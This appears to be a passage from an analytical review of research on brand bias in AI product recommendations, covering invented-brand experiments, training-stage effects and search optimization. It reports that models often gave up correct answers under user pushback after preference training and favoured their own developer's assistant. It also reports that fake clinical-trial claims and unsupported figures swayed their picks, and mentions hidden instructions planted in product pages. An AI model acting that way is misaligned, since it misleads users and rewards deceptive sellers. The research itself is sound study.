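Brand's 1.2% share of the variance depends on how much everything else in the experiment varies, so it doesn't prove that brand hardly matters. If a researcher includes terrible products, quality will account for most of the differences in rank, and brand's share will fall even if the models' preference for known names stays the same.

The average ranks show how much this matters. A rank of 1 is best and 10 is worst.

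| Quality | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

The real name raised a product of medium quality by about four places in a list of ten. It made almost no difference for clearly excellent or clearly bad products, which came first and last respectively under either kind of name.

With these six averages weighted equally, brand accounts for about 4% of the variance between them. This is higher than 1.2% partly because it leaves out variation between individual trials. Without the low-quality row, brand accounts for 28%, and another 28% comes from the way its effect changes with quality. With only the medium row, brand accounts for all of the variance. Brand's share changes because the calculations include different rows, while the models' behaviour stays the same.

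A useful estimate would therefore need to reflect the range of quality that shoppers face. If most of the moisturizers an assistant considers have similar prices and ratings between 4.4 and 4.7, the available evidence may often barely favor one over another. However, Chu and Hou's third sub-experiment suggests that a visible gap of 0.1 stars would decide many of these choices.

In their published prompt for choices between two products, Chu and Hou tell the model to base its decision on description, price, rating and review count. Brand isn't on that list, so the wording may have reduced its influence. People who ask for "the best moisturizer" give no such instruction and no table of specifications, so the assistant is freer to rely on what it learned about each brand in training.

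### Whether preferring the known name is a mistake

When two products have identical specifications, choosing the known brand can be reasonable. An assistant whose training data often mentions CeraVe has some evidence that the moisturizer exists, that shops sell it, and that many people have used it without a scandal. It has no such evidence for a brand missing from that data, and nothing else distinguishes the two products.

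The perfect score in the first sub-experiment is also a poor measure of how strong the preference is. Suppose a model estimates a 91% chance that the known product will satisfy the user and a 90% chance for each of the others. If it tries to give the best single recommendation, it should name the known product every time. A much larger difference in confidence would produce the same score of 100%. The third sub-experiment is more informative because it measures what it takes to overcome the preference.

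The prompt gave each invented product a 4.5-star rating from 5,000 reviews, which, if genuine, would supply the missing evidence that thousands of people had tried it. But a moisturizer with that many reviews would usually leave some trace on the web, and these names had left almost none, which was a reason to doubt the listing. Such a product could be a recent launch, or its seller could have bought the reviews, so a cautious shopper would be wary of it too.

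People often rely on names more than these models did. The recognition heuristic, a theory in psychology, says that when recognition is a good guide to what people want to know, they choose a recognized option over an unrecognized one regardless of other information. *The devil you know* (Thoma and Williams, 2013) tested this by showing people pairs of products, one famous and one unknown, with invented ratings. According to Holmes Report's *familiarity trumps unfavorable reviews*, people chose the famous brand 65% of the time even when it had the worse rating.

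Decision Science News' *Recognition can be stronger than perception* recounts a 1990 peanut butter experiment by Hoyer and Brown. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, 75% of tasters preferred the one with a known label. When the known label was on a worse peanut butter, 73% still preferred it. In Chu and Hou's similar test, the models chose the real brand with the worse specifications only 3% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, since the tasters had to judge quality for themselves while the models could read it off a list. Still, replacing human shoppers with assistants won't necessarily increase the advantage of a famous name.

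### Invented brands and small real ones

The experiment compares a known brand with invented ones, but the worry about entrenchment is about real small companies. A small company may have a website, a few hundred reviews and some mentions on a skincare forum, so its name might appear occasionally in the training data. That limited exposure could be enough to avoid whatever disadvantage the invented names had.

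Chu and Hou argue that the models were favouring known names rather than penalizing unknown ones. A small quality advantage was enough to overcome the bias, whereas a penalty should take a large one. Anker was also harder to beat than Duracell, but a general penalty for unknown names should be equally large whatever the competitor.

These arguments rule out a large, uniform penalty but not a small one combined with a preference for particular brands. The difference between Anker and Duracell shows that the known brand's identity matters, but the two effects could both be present. Adding small real brands to the lists, with the same specifications, would help separate them. If the models treated a little-known real brand like an invented one, the result would apply to many small makers. If they often chose it over CeraVe in a tie, the result would apply mainly to products a model has never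 encountered, such as those launched after its training.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) tracked 50 real brands, though it didn't hold their specifications equal. The brands came from five industries, such as payment services and consulting, and each industry's ten included both revenue leaders and smaller regional companies. Żatuchin, who also works at the company Rankfor.AI, asked three AI systems 250 questions and recorded which of the brands they named. In the February 2026 round, the brands appeared at fairly similar rates, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.30.

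This is far less extreme than one brand being chosen every time, but Chu and Hou asked for a single product, whereas an answer that names six payment services has room for smaller ones. Some of the questions also named individual brands. Żatuchin suggests that fine-tuning may encourage models to name several plausible options, which would work against the effect of frequency in the training text, but did not measure either effect.

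Models also learn more than a brand's name from training text. What a model has learned about CeraVe probably includes its ingredients, dermatologists' opinions and customer complaints. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their design measures the combined effect of all this and cannot isolate frequency. Two brands with equal exposure could do very differently in a tie if reviewers praised one and criticized the other. The experiment shows that a known name causes models to prefer a product when nothing else differs, which is an important part of the second claim. Whether the number of mentions causes this preference remains untested.

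### Claims that imitate evidence

If a tenth of a star can overcome a famous name, a sentence of marketing might too. In their second experiment, Chu and Hou again gave the real and invented products identical specifications, but added sales copy to the invented one. They tried five kinds of copy and recorded how often the invented brand won. Without copy, it won about 4% of the time.

| Kind of copy added | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All models |
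|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert authority | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Popularity with other users | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with a higher price | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Warning of harm without the product | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

The authority copy claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had shown it to work. The trial was fictitious. Chu and Hou calculate that the claim was worth as much as 0.17 extra stars or a 15.3% discount.

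Choosing the product would have been sensible if the claim had been true, since a successful trial is a better reason to buy a moisturizer than a familiar name. The mistake was accepting the seller's claim without evidence. Pressure to buy quickly had much less effect, which suggests that the models responded more to apparent evidence than to persuasive language in general.

More extreme claims did not always work better. The strongest version added a Stanford partnership, a journal publication, an award and a 97% recommendation rate. It raised the invented brand's win rate to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 100% with Gemini, but lowered it from 55.0% to 8.8% with Claude. Combining the moderate authority copy with claims about other users also lowered the rate with Claude, to 21.2%. Claude may have treated the heavier copy as less credible, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

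### Rewriting real product pages

Generative engine optimization includes writing product text so that AI systems favor the product. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies these edits by the part of the page they change, the kind of change, and the signal they are meant to strengthen. A maker might move test results to the top so that a model finds them easily, add a citation to make the page look more credible, reword a description to match common requests, or hide an instruction addressed to the model. The paper warns that comparisons between methods can be misleading if one can rewrite a whole page and another can only add a sentence. For the same reason, the success of adding an invented clinical trial is a poor guide to what honest rewording can achieve.

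Honest rewording seems to achieve little. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting real descriptions of Amazon products, video games and books, along with web pages used to answer questions, made a model mention the item earlier in its answer. The methods included giving the text a more authoritative tone, simplifying it and adding quotations. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. An authoritative tone moved Amazon products up by 0.11 places on average. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and most moved Amazon products down.

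These results are consistent with Chu and Hou's. The real products already differed in features and purpose, which gave the models other grounds for choosing between them, and a change of tone added no new ones. Chu and Hou removed every other difference and then added a specific claim of clinical success. The two experiments suggest that marketing copy has the most influence when options are nearly tied and when it appears to contain new evidence.

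Position in the model's input mattered much more than rewriting. When Puerto and colleagues placed an Amazon product's description first among the ten, GPT-4o-mini moved it up 2.77 places on average. If a search engine tends to put famous brands near the top, those brands could gain an advantage from their position even with a model that has no preference for their names.

Chu and Hou's small retrieval test shows that search can also work against a well-known brand. They used software that selected products by how closely the descriptions matched the request and gave no weight to fame. The real brand ranked 8.5th out of ten on average. When the software passed only the top five products to the models, the real brand was never among them, so the models never recommended it. When it passed on all ten, the models chose the real brand every time. Commercial search engines use many other signals,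 so this result shows only that a preference for a known name cannot help a product that search has already removed.

Newer assistants remain sensitive to product text. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) created websites for 80 fictional brands, each selling six versions of the same product. One version had its original description and reviews, and the other five had text rewritten by different optimization methods. They gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok the addresses of each brand's six pages and asked for a ranking. Prices were within 0.2% of each brand's base price.

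If the text had no effect, a given version would come first about 17% of the time by chance. Text written by a method called CORE came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. CORE repeatedly revises the text in response to a model's rankings, and its last rounds used rankings from ChatGPT itself. This may explain some of its success on ChatGPT, though it also did well on Gemini and Grok.

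The advantage varied with the order of the links and the assistant. When prices were equal, CORE's text came first on ChatGPT for 73.8% to 93.8% of brands, depending on the order of the six links. On Gemini, it came first for 82.5% with links in random order but for under 30% in each of two fixed orders. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, put the original version first most often, at 44.9%, and ranked CORE's version last on average. A maker who tunes a page for one assistant can therefore lower its ranking on another.

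All six versions described products from the same unfamiliar brand, so this study can't show whether optimized text would beat a famous name. It does show that some of the methods benefit from false precision. All 80 descriptions from a method designed to add statistics contained numbers that the product specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". On ChatGPT, this method came first for 10% of brands, compared with 2.5% for the honest original.

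### When every maker makes the same claim

Brands tend to imitate a tactic that works. In their third experiment, Chu and Hou again used lists of one real and nine invented brands, all with the same specifications, and varied how many of the invented brands used the authority copy. The real brand always had a neutral description. The table shows how often the models recommended the real brand.

| Invented brands making the claim | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All models |
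|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% |

The first invented brand to make the claim received about 80% of the recommendations. When all nine invented brands made it, they received about 6% in total, or 0.7% each. The claim no longer distinguished one invented brand from another, and the models mostly recommended the familiar brand again.

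But the real brand's recovery is odd, because judged on the descriptions alone, nine products that cite clinical trials should beat one that doesn't. The models may have given less weight to a claim that appeared repeatedly in the same list. The invented brands' copy all came from one template, down to the number of trial participants. Real makers would write different claims, so the real brand might recover more slowly against them.

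Chu and Hou compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had. Their data fit only the first half of that description. Making the claim always increased an invented brand's share of recommendations, so each brand had a reason to make it. But the invented brands were slightly better off when all of them made the claim, with 0.7% of recommendations each, than when none did and they got no recommendations. The makers face a prisoner's dilemma only if writing and maintaining the copy costs more than this small gain is worth. Shoppers could lose either way, because they would be reading more false claims.

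The finding that invented brands stopped being recommended if they didn't make the claim needs the same correction. In trials where only some competitors made the claim, the invented brands that didn't make it received none of the 1,414 recommendations. But they had also received none before anyone made the claim, so only the real brand had recommendations to lose.

Puerto and colleagues also found that gains shrank as more products used the same rewriting method, falling towards zero when all of them did. This is partly because products compete for a limited number of places and cannot all move up. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, concludes that tests that optimize only one page cannot predict what happens once a method spreads. It recommends testing with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of pages optimized.

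A known brand can also add claims of authority to its product description, and it may have real trials to cite. Chu and Hou did not test this response, so their results probably overstate how long a challenger could keep its early lead. If both brands make equally convincing claims, their descriptions are tied again, and the known brand won nearly every tie in these experiments.

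## Why the brand a model names differs from the one it recommends

Chu and Hou made models choose between one brand they knew and nine that did not exist. But most shopping questions involve several brands that a model knows well, and among those it often doesn't choose the best-known one. Parikh collected the most direct evidence of this in autumn 2026 by questioning 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service, from soda to cloud providers.

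### Four questions about one category

The models answered four questions in each category. For running shoes, they were:

- Name: "Name a running shoe brand."
- Choose: "Choose a running shoe brand."
- Recommend: "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?"
- Recommend, then pick: the same request for a recommendation, followed by "Which one would you pick?"

The first three also told the model to reply with only the name. The last was a short conversation in which the model could write freely, and the model usually gave a list before its pick. For each question, Parikh compared the consensus brand, the most common answer across all the models, with the consensus for "name". Parikh also measured how often a model gave the same brand that it most often gave for "name".

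| Question | Categories, out of 42, where the consensus brand changed | Answers matching the model's own named brand |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 89% |
| Choose | 6 | 73% |
| Recommend | 16 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 | 31% |

The first row shows 89% because models do not always give the same answer twice. If a model simply gave the brand with the most exposure in training, the other rows would show about the same figure, since a brand's exposure does not depend on the question.

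Some of the 26 changes appeared as soon as the question asked for a choice, and others only at the final pick:

| Category | Named | Chosen | Recommended | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Chrome | Firefox | Firefox | Firefox |
| Running shoe | Nike | Nike | Brooks | Brooks |
| Airline | Delta | Delta | Singapore Airlines | Singapore Airlines |
| Credit card | Visa | Visa | Chase | Chase |
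| Search engine | Google | Google | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Supermarket | Walmart | Walmart | Walmart | Aldi |
| Bank | Chase | Chase | Chase | Ally Bank |

In the other 16 categories, the named brand was also the final pick. Some changes have a practical reason. Visa runs a payment network and banks issue the cards, so Chase is a more useful answer for someone who wants a card.

The famous brand a model named still appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists and came first in 60% of those, so it topped about half of all first answers. When asked to pick one brand from a list that included it, the model chose it 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected from a random draw. The famous brand therefore loses its lead mainly when the user asks this second question, and most buyers in Tannenbaum's purchase conversations left after the first answer.

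When Parikh split the naming answers into two halves, both had the same consensus brand in every category, so the differences are too large to be noise. Wording had a larger effect than noise. Dropping the name-only instruction changed the consensus in 7% of categories for "name" and in about 30% for "choose" and "recommend", but the gap between naming and recommending remained. Asking "Which running shoe brand would you pick?" without first asking for a list changed the consensus in only 15 categories, so much of the rise from 16 to 26 may come from writing a list first, or from the freer format, rather than from the word "pick".

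The questions gave no details about the user, so the results apply best to requests that also lack them. The results also mostly describe answers from memory. In a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web while answering the two-part question but did not in any of the 42 categories. ChatGPT and Gemini cited web sources in most of their answers to the real requests that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected, so a shopper using an app may get a different answer.

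### How small the recommended brands are

Parikh describes the named brands as market leaders and the picked ones as mostly niche or specialist, but did not check this against sales figures. The description is accurate for browsers. According to ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* (2025), Chrome had 71.86% of desktop use in October 2025 and Firefox had 4.45%.

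Nike is a larger company than Brooks, but Brooks had the largest share of performance running shoes at specialist US shops in early 2026 and about 20% of the market at national retailers, according to SGB's *Brooks Running Bangs Out 23 Percent Growth in First Quarter* (2026). SGI News' *Brooks Running Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports that the market research firm Circana also ranked Brooks first in adult performance running shoes at those national retailers. Models may therefore recommend Brooks because it is popular in running shoes, and name Nike because it is popular in sportswear generally. We can't conclude that models recommended the less popular option in all 26 categories without comparing each pair's market shares in the relevant category.

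### When the product is the assistant itself

The models' most common answer was Siri when they were asked to name an AI assistant and Claude when they were asked to recommend one, but their recommendations depended heavily on which company had built them. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. Developers train on much of the same public web text, so differences in exposure to the brand are unlikely to explain the 77-point gap.

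Identity is a more plausible cause. Lehr and colleagues found that models favoured whichever assistant they were told they were. This happened even with Kingo, an assistant the researchers had invented, so praise of Kingo in the training text could not have caused the preference. But Parikh only observed the gap for Claude and did not vary what the models were told, so the evidence for this explanation comes from a different task.

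The preference did not extend to all of a developer's products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other developers' models did. This is a little surprising, because Lehr and colleagues found that models also favoured their own companies and chief executives in word associations.

### Frequent overall and frequent in advice

To find where the other recommendations come from, Parikh used three sets of open models, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Each set includes a copy saved after every training stage. The first copy is the base model, which has only had pretraining but can already finish a sentence that gives advice.

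Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Parikh repeated the comparison in the 16 categories where the recommended brand differs from the named one. Phrasing the prompt as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of these categories, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one.

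This suggests that two frequencies matter: how often a brand appears in the training text, and how often it appears there as a recommendation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a corpus mentions Chrome a million times and Firefox 200,000 times, but that 3,000 of its sentences recommend Firefox and only 2,000 recommend Chrome. A model that matched this text would favour Chrome in most contexts, but after "I recommend" it would favour Firefox by 60% to 40%. Only the overall count is likely to reflect how many people use each browser, because people who write browser recommendations may be unusually interested in browsers.

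The claim that frequent mention makes a model choose an option must therefore specify where the mentions occur. Even then, it is a hypothesis, because Parikh did not count brands in advice sentences in the pretraining text. A base model could instead have learned to associate Firefox with privacy and learned that advice often mentions privacy.

How common a word is in general text is a poor guide even to the first word a model gives. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a companion study, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as trees, tools and vegetables, and compared the answers with each word's frequency in general text. The models' top answer was the most common word in only 14 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" appeared 4 times in 828. Frequency had some influence, with an average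 correlation of 0.30 between how common a word was and how often models gave it. But the top answer averaged 63% of the total, compared with the 12% expected if models had picked words in proportion to frequency.

### What each training stage changes

A base model and a finished assistant respond so differently to a plain request that comparing their answers would be misleading. Parikh therefore gave every copy the same short list, containing the named brand, the picked brand and one other, and began the reply with "I'd pick". The probability of each name as the next words then gives the picked brand's share against the named brand:

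p(picked) / (p(picked) + p(named)).

Base models favour whatever comes first in a list, so Parikh averaged the results over both orders and then over the 26 categories where the two brands differ.

| Pipeline | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
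| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

The base models already leaned slightly towards the picked brand. Supervised fine-tuning changed this lean little, and reduced it in the two OLMo models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then strengthened it in all three. Reinforcement learning, a last stage that rewards answers a program can check, barely changed it. From the base model to the end of DPO, the lean grew by roughly 18, 15 and 10 points, which is less than the figures in the last column.

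Fine-tuning had a small effect even though its examples included famous brands. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, answers to requests for recommendations in these categories mentioned the named brand first 43 times and the picked brand 8 times. In Tulu 3's data, the counts were 16 and 2. These answers are a tiny share of the millions of examples, but they favour the market leaders, while DPO moved the models away from them.

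The timing is doubtful for one of the three pipelines, OLMo 3 7B. Parikh also had each model choose from lists that the fine-tuned copy had written, and compared calculated probabilities with the picks the models generated. For OLMo 3 7B, the calculated share of the picked brand rose from 37% to 51% at DPO, but its share in generated picks rose only from 34% to 36%, and reached 42% after reinforcement learning. Users see generated picks, so the small rise at DPO weakens the evidence from the pipeline with the largest effect. In the other two pipelines, the share in generated picks rose clearly at DPO, by 11 and 15 points.

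When OLMo 3.1 32B answered a request directly, without a list, its preference had already shifted a good deal during supervised fine-tuning. All three pipelines come from Ai2 and share much of their recipe, so they are not independent tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning went from 58% as a base model to 79% when finished, but without copies from the stages in between, we can't tell when the change happened.

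### A preference with almost no examples

OLMo 3's preference data seems to contain too few answers favoring picked brands such as Brooks and Firefox to explain why the model recommends them. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs for requests that mentioned one of the 26 categories along with a word such as "recommend" or "best". The preferred answer gave the picked brand first in three pairs, and the rejected answer did so in one.

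Some other habits of language models have a clearer source in their training data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. Nobody has found a comparable set of brand recommendations in training data.

The change also affects choices other than brands. Most models answer ketchup when asked to name a sauce but pesto when asked to choose one. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose, the probability of pesto was 5% in the base model, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while the probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. This example is striking but not typical. Across 23 everyday categories where the models' named and chosen answers differ, DPO strengthened the effect of the word "choose" on the odds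 by a factor of about 1.5 in OLMo 3 7B, 1.2 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 1.1 in Tulu.

The mathematics of DPO suggests how a model could learn a preference that its data never mentions. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) the probability it gave before this stage. DPO treats

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

as the answer's score, where β is a constant, and trains the model so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. In half of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The score that best explains such pairs is the logarithm of p(large) / p(small), where these are the probabilities that the two models would write y. Training therefore pushes the new model towards anything the large model is more likely to write than the small one, and this can carry over to subjects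 that the pairs never covered.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested this with a different trait, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. OLMo 3 7B did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Only 11 of the preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in wrongly. The researchers then trained on only the pairs from the two Qwen models, and the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the difference came from which model's answers were preferred.

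Parikh suspects that brand preferences arise similarly, from the models that judge or write the preferred answers. Tulu 3 allows a partial test because GPT-4o rated all its preference data. In categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favours, DPO moved Tulu's pick 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand (90% interval 2 to 14).

This result doesn't establish that Tulu learned its preference from the judge, for two reasons. Parikh questioned the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated the data. More seriously, models agree so much that the brand GPT-4o chooses will often be the one other models choose too. If DPO moved Tulu towards the most common choice for some unrelated reason, it would often move Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice as well.

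The same test showed no detectable effect in the OLMo pipelines. Their picks moved by −4 and +3 points relative to Qwen3-32B's favourite brand, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. This is a problem for the theory, because Blank and colleagues found strong transfer from the same model. The formula may explain the result. Under it, only the difference between the large and small Qwen models transfers, so no preference for Brooks would transfer if both models would recommend it. Parikh measured only the large one. Swapping the labels, as Blank and colleagues did, and then repeating the brand questions would be a much better test.

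If judges do turn out to be responsible, their preferences also need explaining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models, which score answers during training, differ in their values depending on the base model they are built from, even when the preference data is the same. A brand preference learned from a judge could therefore still come indirectly from pretraining text.

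### Sameness and choice

Other studies of the same kinds of model, which measure how similar a model's answers are to one another, find that the main change happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and found that the answers were already very similar in meaning after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO made them only slightly more similar.

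Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples to test whether such examples create a model's favourites. Teaching it the format of a metaphor, with no examples about time, was enough to make "time is a river" a favourite. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still chose a river in 48% of its answers. With five to seven copies of that example, it learned the comparison. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies favourites from pretraining but does not introduce them, which seems right for rare examples but too strong for repeated ones. Their evidence covers five topics and one small base model.

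Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which a model loses diversity depends on its training data. They compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, measuring variety in meaning as a share of the base model's. The version trained on the worked reasoning of two other models lost 62% at supervised fine-tuning and 4% at DPO. The version trained on more varied sources lost 38% and 23%. Fine-tuning accounted for the larger loss in both versions, although Parikh cites the paper as tracing the loss to DPO. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that in Zephyr, an older pipeline, the two stages reduced the number of distinct answers by about the same amount.

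These results are compatible with Parikh's, because a model's usual recommendation can change while its answers stay equally varied. For example, a model might recommend Nike 80% of the time and Brooks 20% after fine-tuning, and the reverse after DPO. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, saw something similar when they asked models for random numbers. A base model's favourite numbers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Fine-tuning fixed the model on one set of favourites, and later stages mostly shifted probability among them. Nobody has yet measured both the variety of a model's brand recommendations and its usual recommendation in the same experiment.

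### A niche favourite that every model shares

Models that recommend Firefox do not show popularity bias towards Chrome, but they still send most users to one browser. In the average category, the consensus brand received 76% of answers when models named a brand and between 60% and 69% for the other three questions, so recommendations were only slightly less concentrated than naming. For each of the 12 developers with at least three models in the study, the consensus brand for naming differed from the one for picking in more than half the categories.

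In the earlier example of 100 users and three options, an assistant that always names the second option has the same coverage and Gini coefficient as one that always names the first. It gives 35 users their best option, compared with 40 for the first. For a small brewery, it makes little difference whether Heineken or Sierra Nevada is the only beer named in the answer. The choice may matter for the market as a whole, since sending buyers to a smaller rival could weaken a dominant brand.

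Even when models move away from the most common answer, their answers usually don't vary much. In the word census, Parikh found that when models did not answer "ketchup" for a condiment, 91% of their answers were "mustard". When asked for any brand, models most often said Nike, and 89% of the remaining answers were Apple. An earlier round of the census asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian.

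## Which options are left out, and what more detail in the request changes

An assistant that lists five beers has more room to include one from a small brewery than an assistant that names a single favourite. But users can't choose a beer from the answer if the list leaves it out, however good it is. Omission here means leaving out an option that would have been a reasonable recommendation.

Finding what an assistant leaves out requires a list of options from another source. Malthouse and colleagues compiled one for each of five categories: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They took the leading brands from Kantar and Statista market research and added others that models had named in trial runs. They then asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands, specifying only the type of product they were looking for, such as a cordless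 drill. They repeated each request 40 times per model, producing 240 lists per category and 1,200 in total.

### Well-known brands that never appear

The researchers scored each brand in two ways. Brand recommendation probability, or BRP@5, is the share of lists that include the brand:

BRP@5 = (number of lists that include the brand) / n,

where n is the number of lists. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, also takes account of position. If r(j) is the brand's position in list j, then

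MRR = Σ (1 / r(j)) / n,

and a list that omits the brand adds zero to the sum. For example, a jacket brand that comes second in all 240 lists has a BRP@5 of 100% and an MRR of 0.5. A brand that comes first in 120 lists and is missing from the other 120 also has an MRR of 0.5, but its BRP@5 is only 50%.

Several large brands scored zero on both measures. No model named L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI Co-op for hiking jackets, Craftsman or Black+Decker for drills, Braun or Philips for coffee makers, or Freshpet for cat food.

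The limit of five brands explains part of this. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi filled every drill list, so no other brand could appear. Craftsman's zero means it was never in the models' first five, but it might have come sixth every time. An assistant that gave longer answers might have included it, and one that named a single drill would have left out Ryobi as well.

### Popular by which measure

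Malthouse and colleagues first measured popularity by salience, Kantar's score for how readily a brand comes to shoppers' minds, and found little connection with how prominently the models listed a brand. By this measure, the omitted brands were not simply the least popular. The connection was strongest for cruises, where the two most salient lines, Carnival (177) and Royal Caribbean (162), were among the most prominent in the lists. But Viking, with a salience of 70, also ranked well, while Disney Cruise Line, at 111, had an MRR of just 0.015. For drills and jackets, the models leaned towards expensive brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx.

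By contrast, Google search interest correlated with MRR at 0.63 across 82 brands, after transformations to reduce the influence of extreme values. This pooled figure is rough because the search scores were comparable only within a category. But in a regression that allowed each category its own average, search interest was still the strongest of five predictors, and advertising spending added almost nothing.

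The two results may differ because they rely on different measures of fame. Kantar scores brands across a broad category such as clothing or power tools, while the researchers counted searches that combined the brand with the product, such as "L.L.Bean hiking jacket". A company can be famous for clothing without many people looking for its hiking jackets. Kantar's drill data also dated from 2022 and covered only leading brands, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

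A larger study, *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), supports the link with search. It collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy, and measured the popularity of 1,176 brands by monthly Google searches for their names. The most-searched fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the assistant, and the least-searched fifth in under 1%. These percentages are low partly because each sector covered 20 different questions, and a car insurer, for example, would not be a relevant answer to a question about travel insurance. The study included only brands that at least one assistant had named five times, so it compares brands that get some recommendations and does not cover those that are never recommended.

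Market share appears to be a poor guide to how often AI assistants mention a brand, at least for American insurers. Recamara (2026), in *AI chatbots don't recommend insurers in proportion to their market share*, reports that Amica's share of mentions in answers about home insurance was 10.8 times its market share. The figure comes from Brainpan.AI, which measures brands' visibility in AI answers and benefits if insurers think they need such measurements.

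The models favour brands that people search for, but do not reliably favour those with the most customers or the most familiar names. None of these comparisons measured how well the brands fit users' needs, so they can't establish popularity bias.

### Describing the buyer's needs

The third premise of the argument that assistants entrench dominant options is that an open request contains nothing to correct a preference for well-known names. If that is right, a fuller request should bring in other brands. Malthouse and colleagues tested this for Craftsman and L.L.Bean, using descriptions of 20 people who needed a drill and 20 who needed a jacket. One came from a teacher who wanted something tough, waterproof and affordable for school trips. None mentioned either brand. The researchers then tried wording from the two brands' own marketing, which ordinary shoppers would be unlikely to use.

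| Request | Lists with Craftsman | Lists with L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0% | 0% |
| Description of a buyer's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Wording from the brand's marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The last row shows that the models associate both brands with the right kind of product. However, they rarely mention L.L.Bean when someone describes an ordinary need it is meant to serve. A brand's absence from the answer to a bare request is therefore weak evidence that the brand is missing from the training text.

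Describing a need helped Craftsman much more than L.L.Bean, but it is hard to say whether either brand was chosen as often as it should have been. Nobody determined which jacket was best for the teacher, so 5.4% could be too low or about right. Both brands also started at zero, so their rates could only rise. The paper is inconsistent about where the descriptions came from. According to its method section, they came from a general library of 100 prompts, but according to its limitations section, the researchers wrote them for these two brands. If the researchers did write them for these brands, other shoppers' descriptions might help the brands less.

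Most people also give far less detail. The teacher's request was 32 words long, four times the median length of the real requests that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected.

Monaco and colleagues tested many more brands and found a smaller effect. Describing the buyer reduced the advantage of popular brands by up to about a fifth. The descriptions were three sentences placed before some questions, covering the buyer's stage of life, experience with the product and attitude to price. Without a description, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another had a share of answers about 0.98 percentage points higher. With one, the gap fell to 0.80 points for one kind of buyer and 0.85 for another. For a third kind it was 0.89, which was not a statistically significant change.

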